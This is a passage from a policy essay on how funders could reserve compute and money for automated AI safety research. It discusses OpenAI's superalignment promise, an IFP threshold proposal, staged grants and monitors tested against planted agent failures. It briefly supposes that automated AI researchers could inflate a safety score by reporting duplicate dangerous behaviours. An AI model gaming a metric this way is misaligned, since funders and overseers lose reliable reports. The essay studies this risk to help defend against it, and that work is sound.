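Researchers who want to use AI labour need chips as well as money, and AI companies control many of the best chips. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team over the following four years. The team's goal was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it with large amounts of compute.

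The promise was like a reserve in some ways, since it had a purpose, a quantity and a team to use it. But it had no published schedule, and outsiders could not check how much compute the team received. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

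OpenAI has not published figures that would show how much of the promised compute it delivered. The wording also gave the company flexibility. The promise covered 20% of the compute secured "to date", a fixed amount, and OpenAI had four years to supply it while its total compute was growing quickly. If that total grew tenfold, the whole promise would equal only 2% of it. Most people who heard "20%" probably thought a fifth of the company's chips would be working on safety every day.

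A better promise would specify the number of chip-hours due each quarter, who can refuse a request, and for what reason. An outside auditor would publish how many chip-hours the researchers received. The company would still control the chips, however, and would be most tempted to withhold them when competition was fiercest. A foundation that signs its own contract with a cloud provider has a legal claim to the compute, which a team inside a company lacks.

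### Moving compute past a threshold

An IFP proposal could put far more compute into safety work than any foundation could buy. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP thought the request was too vague and proposed a more specific version. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for that research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work.

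This is a sensible trigger for a reserve because the resources grow along with the danger. A company that is automating its research very quickly must have a lot of compute and capable AI researchers, which a large safety project needs. The company could also keep its staff and chips busy, so it would lose less than in a complete halt like the pauses of 2026. IFP expects AI could still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today.

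The proposal still lacks most of what a reserve needs. IFP doesn't specify the thresholds, and wants CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, to write guidelines first. The proposal refers to incentives, so a company could presumably refuse. It also has no list of safety projects. Without one, a company that suddenly moved thousands of chips to safety research might have to find uses for them within a day, and some of those uses would probably be poor.

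A larger gap is that companies could satisfy the rule without doing any safety research. IFP would let them move resources either to making AI safer, which includes strengthening society's defences, or to spreading existing AI through new products and more computing for customers. Most companies would prefer the second option because it earns money. That may still reduce the danger, since those chips would no longer be speeding up AI research. But a government that wants more safety research would have to reserve a share of the resources for it and check that the company had not just relabelled existing work.

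Some of IFP's other recommendations suit a donor who wants to prepare now. IFP proposes philanthropist-funded prizes for ways to verify what an AI developer is doing, along with hardware test sites and a data centre that outsiders can fully inspect. These take years to build and test, so nobody could improvise them after a threshold had been crossed.

### Grants that grow as a method proves itself

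A researcher at an AI safety organisation has proposed a way for funders to find projects that can use $100 million. The funder starts with a small grant and agrees with the research team on what evidence would justify more money. In the simplest version, the team plots some measure of safety against spending. If the line keeps rising, the funder quickly makes the next grant, perhaps within months.

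| Stage | Computing | Staff and other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the method works | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Extend the graph | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Run it at full scale | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million |

The arrangement resembles the two-stage trigger for floods, since the expensive step depends on the result of a cheap first step. Suppose a foundation funds 20 teams at the first stage, four pass, and two of those pass the second. The foundation spends $100 million on the first stage, $56 million on the second and $216 million on the third, a total of $372 million for two methods that work at full scale. Giving all 20 teams the full $127 million at the start would cost $2.54 billion and produce the same two methods.

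The scheme depends entirely on the graph, but AI researchers working at great speed may find ways to raise the measured score without making anything safer. If the measure is the number of dangerous behaviours found in a model, for example, they could report hundreds of versions of the same behaviour. According to the proposal, this could happen but would at least be informative, because the funder would learn to stop. The funder would learn that only if somebody noticed the problem. A funder should therefore pay for a second test that the research team can't see, and withhold the $108 million until the method passes it.

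The researcher's employer builds tools for monitoring AI and would be a natural applicant, so the researcher has a stake in this advice. The staged design is still good, because it would vet projects before an emergency and establish their costs and results. A funder could also stop after the second stage and keep the last $108 million for a shock, which would make the project a pre-approved reserve in the full sense.

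### What a ready project needs

An automated safety project is ready when it has a tested method, a way to check the results, and assured access to AI models and chips. A road project similarly needs drawings, inspections and crews. Some kinds of research are much closer to being ready than others, judging by the difficulties the grant proposal describes.

| Research | How people can check it | How ready it seems |
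|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents for bad behaviour | Plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches | Closest |
| Automated searches for dangerous behaviour | Count distinct failures, with experts confirming that they are serious | Fairly close, but the test situations are often unrealistic |
| Measuring how a model tends to behave | Judge whether the tests are realistic and measure the right thing | Further off |
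| New ideas about how to align AI | Experts argue about whether an idea is any good | Furthest |

The best evidence that AI can already do such work comes from an Anthropic experiment described by IFP. Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test hypotheses on the same open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the researchers.

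This result is impressive, but Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and the comparison was very small, with two people working on one problem. The problem also had a score, so the models could tell whether an idea had worked. The result is therefore encouraging for the top half of the table, but much less so for the bottom half, where no score exists. The researcher behind the grant proposal found that models were surprisingly bad at producing original ideas about alignment, though newer ones may have improved.

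A foundation could therefore start with monitoring. It could pay a team to build a monitor, plant 1,000 failures in records of AI agents at work, and measure how many more the monitor catches with each extra $1 million of computing. Independent researchers would plant a different set of failures for the final check. If the catch rate kept rising with spending, the foundation would have a project that could use a lot of money within days of an incident.

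The testing would go out of date faster than a road design, because companies release new AI models every few months and a monitor that works on one may not work on the next. Suppose repeating the tests costs $5 million a year, the yearly chance of a shock is one in five, and the other chances are the same as in "What a reserve costs and when it is worth it". To justify that cost, the project would need to produce a benefit of about $71 million when used (5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 71). That is a lot for a road repair but plausible for research that might prevent a serious AI accident.

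Access to models is the easiest of the three needs to overlook because researchers normally have it, but an emergency could take it away. The government's June order cut researchers off from two of Anthropic's best models, and OpenAI's September pause stopped its most capable models from using tools. A safety project that relied on any of these would have stopped at the worst time, as the British blood study did when its survey cancelled fieldwork. A funder could reduce the risk by testing each method on models from at least two companies and on one whose weights it can keep and run itself. It could also ask governments and companies to add an exception for approved safety research to their shutdown rules before those rules are needed, with limits on what the model can reach.
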